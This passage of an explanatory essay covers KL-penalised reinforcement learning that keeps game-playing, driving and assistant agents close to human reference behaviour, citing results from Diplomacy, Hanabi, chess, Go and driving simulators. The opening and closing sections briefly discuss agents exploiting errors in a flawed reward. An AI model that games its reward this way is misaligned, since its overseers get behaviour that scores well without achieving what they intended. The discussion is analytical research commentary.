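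These results are about keeping abilities, so they offer little reassurance about a flawed reward. Favouring the nearest high-scoring policy doesn't help if every high-scoring policy exploits the same mistake in the reward.

### The three objectives side by side

| | Pure matching | Pure reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Records of suitable people acting in similar situations | A reward for anything the system might do, from human comparisons or automatic checks | A reference model and a reward |
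| Ability beyond humans | Some, from combining many people's knowledge | No built-in limit | Possible, but a higher β keeps the system closer to the reference |
| Typical failure | Copies common mistakes and wrongdoing | Exploits errors and omissions in the reward, and loses variety | Exploits the reward if β is too low, and barely improves on the reference if it is too high |
| Available guarantee | A small forward divergence limits departures from a predictable expert | The best possible result if the reward is right, and none if it is wrong | With a bounded reward, a cap on how much likelier any response can become, which is loose when β is small |

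## Where has keeping agents close to human behaviour helped?

The best evidence for combining a reward with a human reference comes from tasks where an agent has to act among people, such as driving and cooperative games. In these tasks, the reward often doesn't determine which of several good solutions to adopt, and an agent does badly if it adopts one that nobody else uses.

### Conventions that no human shares

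Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, where an agent learns by playing copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play in principle leads to a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone if the game is balanced. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee no longer holds when a game involves cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. There may be countless ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that developed a language among themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

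In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe. Only one can win outright, but players can rarely win without one another's support. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without any human data. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the full game, one DORA among six agents trained on human data did no better than average. One agent trained on human data lost badly among six DORAs.

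A road game shows how a human reference can help. Two agents meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Agents that learn only from one another may settle on either side. Suppose that people keep right 99% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength β, an agent loses 0.01β for always keeping right and 4.6β for always keeping left, so the human convention now scores higher.

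But the penalty also has to be strong enough to change what agents learn. If β is below about 0.12, a group of agents that already keeps left can stay that way, because an agent that switched sides would crash into the others. If β is 0.2, the group can only settle on the right, as people do. Each agent then strays to the left about one time in 15,000, compared with one in 100 for people.

### Searching for good moves that people might play

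Strong game programs search through possible future moves before choosing one. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined this search with a cloned policy, a network trained by maximum likelihood to imitate human players.

The chess and Go experiments used a standard search method that spends more time on moves that have led to good positions so far or that are likely under the cloned policy. This approximately maximises reward with a forward KL penalty. For chess players rated about 1900, the cloned policy alone predicted 53.2% of moves, and search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated about 1100, accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. Stronger players probably plan further ahead, which a cloned policy captures poorly. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains in accuracy are small,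 but the agents also became much stronger, winning more than 85% of games against the cloned policy.

Jacob and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by trying several values. The best penalty for predicting the 1900-rated players was weaker than the best one for the 1100-rated players. The weakest penalty they tried made predictions less accurate than the cloned policy's in both games.

Diplomacy needs a different search because all players move at once. The piKL algorithm first takes up to 30 plausible sets of orders for each player from the cloned policy. A second network estimates how well each combination would turn out. The algorithm then simulates the turn many times. Each simulated player shifts towards orders that have done well so far, with a penalty for reverse divergence from the cloned policy. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies across these simulations.

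With a β of 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With a milder penalty, a β of 0.001, it predicted people less well but still beat search without a penalty on both prediction and score. Jacob and colleagues report that the direction of the divergence was not critical for their purposes.

### Playing Diplomacy against people

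Using a single β assumes that all players are equally close to the cloned policy. Bakhtin and colleagues instead assumed a population of players with different values of β, and trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play in that population. During a game, Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves using β values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with a β of 0.0001.

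That penalty is extremely weak. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so an action that raises the expected score by 0.001 becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the alternatives. The human reference therefore restrains the agent's own choices relatively little and is mainly useful for predicting what the other players will do.

The researchers tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table gives results for players with at least five games, ranked by Elo rating, which accounts for the strength of each player's opponents.

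| Player | Rank out of 43 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best human | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the penalties used in training. BRBot was trained against copies of the cloned policy, without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or BRBot. But in a larger test against other agents, both versions scored 28% or more and BRBot scored 18%, with error margins of one point.

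"Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning" also reports that starting from human play isn't enough to keep an agent close to it. An agent that started from the cloned policy and then trained by self-play without a penalty gradually moved away from human conventions. Diplodocus-High, which trained with the penalty, kept its accuracy at predicting people while its score improved.

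### Cooperating in Hanabi

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and must work out what to play from a limited number of hints. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, note that agents can average 24.61 out of a maximum of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves, but often rely on private conventions that fail with new partners.

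Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used about 240,000 human games to build an AI partner for human players. They first used piKL to model players of different skill levels, then trained an agent to play well with those models while staying fairly close to human play. In single games, 56 volunteers averaged 17.2 points with the agent and 14.5 with a human expert they didn't know. But expert volunteers averaged 19.3 with the agent and 23.1 with a human expert.

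An agent that learned to partner a cloned policy, with no penalty, averaged 16.7 with the same volunteers, a difference from the penalised agent that is well within the margin of error. In repeated games with experts, the penalised agent led by 22.2 to 21.2, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Much of the benefit seems to come from practising with a model of people, and the evidence that the penalty adds more is weaker.

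Testing with real people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to build artificial test partners from more than 100,000 human games. They call coordination between people and AI a significant open challenge.

### Driving among recorded drivers

Driving also has conventions, and getting them wrong is more serious. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained agents with Human-Regularized PPO, which adds a penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They first trained a cloned policy on about 30 minutes of human driving, split into 200 short traffic scenes. They then trained new agents by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise. The penalty was the forward divergence from the cloned policy, with a weight of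 0.06, while the ordinary training objective had a weight of 0.94.

In the training scenes, where the agents shared the road with copies of themselves, 93% reached their destinations and 3% collided. The table shows results from 10,000 new scenes, including tests where one agent drove among recordings of human drivers.

| Training | Reached goal among copies | Reached goal among recorded drivers | Hit a vehicle among recorded drivers | Left the road among recorded drivers |
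|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 44% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play only | 86% | 67% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 87% | 76% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Self-play with and without the penalty looks almost equally good when agents drive among copies of themselves, but the penalty nearly halves collisions with recorded drivers. It also makes the driving more human. In the training scenes, the penalised agents' average displacement from the human drivers' paths was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for self-play alone and 0.31 for imitation. The penalised agents also didn't copy every mistake in the data. Vehicles replaying the recorded human actions in the simulator left the road more than 12% of the time, partly because of errors in the data, while the penalised agents did so far less often in the same scenes.

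Still, a collision rate of 14.7% is very high, and no better than imitation's. Some of the collisions are due to the test, since recorded drivers can't brake or swerve to avoid an agent.

More recent agents are much better. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a faster simulator to give each agent the equivalent of about 60 years of self-play. They also subtracted 1 from an agent's reward when it collided or left the road. The table shows how the agents performed among recorded drivers. An at-fault collision is one that the agent caused.

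| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

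Self-play without human data has improved enormously since 2024, so more practice and a better reward probably account for most of the progress. But adding a little human data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds and made them less severe. The share with an impact above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The penalised agents took longer to reach their destinations, kept more distance and gave way at junctions, but they left the road about twice as often as agents trained by self-play alone.

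The imitation model drove most like humans, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as the penalised agents, which had 30 minutes of human data. On a standard measure of realism, the imitation model scored 0.755, the penalised agents 0.725 and self-play alone 0.680.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) replaced the small cloned policy with a large model of human driving and used the reverse divergence. Realism rose from 0.710 with self-play alone to 0.741. The best imitation model reached 0.766 but ran about ten times slower. Both directions of the divergence have therefore worked in driving as well as in games.

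### Learning norms from successes and failures

Penalising an agent for departing from typical human behaviour also pulls it towards typical human failures. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from the difference between success and failure. They recorded 3,456 encounters in a simple game where one person controls a pedestrian, another controls a car, and both want to cross first without colliding.

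In the encounters that went well, the outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and both respected whoever had the advantage in speed or position. The researchers gave these norms to language models and trained smaller, faster models on the results. When the norm-guided agent played live with people, the total score was 43% higher than in games between two people and nearly four times that of a baseline strategy.

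That baseline must have scored little more than a third as much as pairs of people, so we can't tell from the result whether explicit norms would beat a KL penalty. The result does show that human data can support better coordination than people achieve, if a developer separates the encounters that went well from those that didn't.

### Helping without imitating

An assistant needs to understand its user, but usually shouldn't imitate them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of the user in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. A purely reward-driven model built far too quickly and predicted people's actions badly. A cloned model predicted them well but finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. A piKL model predicted people almost as well as the cloned one and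 finished 75%.

The researchers then trained an assistant to be as useful as possible to the piKL model, with no penalty for acting unlike a person. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The imitator learned from only about nine recorded sessions of human help, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation. But as in Diplomacy, the human reference was most useful for predicting the other party.

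### Why these tasks suit the method

All the agents that improved on imitation had a clear reward, such as points or a safe arrival. The driving rewards left out courtesy and comfort, and the human reference supplied some of both. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it isn't clear whether a penalty for departing from human behaviour can make up for everything missing from a reward. Less is missing in driving, where a crash is obviously bad, than in giving advice, where people may disagree about what a good result is.

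Human data were also plentiful. The 30-minute figure for driving is a little misleading, because the simulator also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from a large collection of recorded traffic. Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their Hanabi method is that it needs large amounts of data.

These experiments also only put agents in situations that people have faced before, and a human reference is least useful outside such situations. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a penalised form of self-play to adapt a model of human driving to cities where it has no recordings, but people already know how to drive in those cities. Even in ordinary traffic, Cornelisse and colleagues found that at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 most difficult scenes.

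Finally, the penalties were weak enough to let the agents improve on the people they learned from. A weak penalty also lets an agent exploit mistakes in its reward, but here the worst possible result was a lost game or a simulated crash.

The experiments measure how well agents predict people, fit in with them and complete a task, but not whether the task is worth doing. Diplodocus predicted its opponents well and used those predictions to beat them. The simulator sets the driving agents' destinations, and a driver who gives way at junctions is just as easy to share a road with when fleeing a crime as when commuting.
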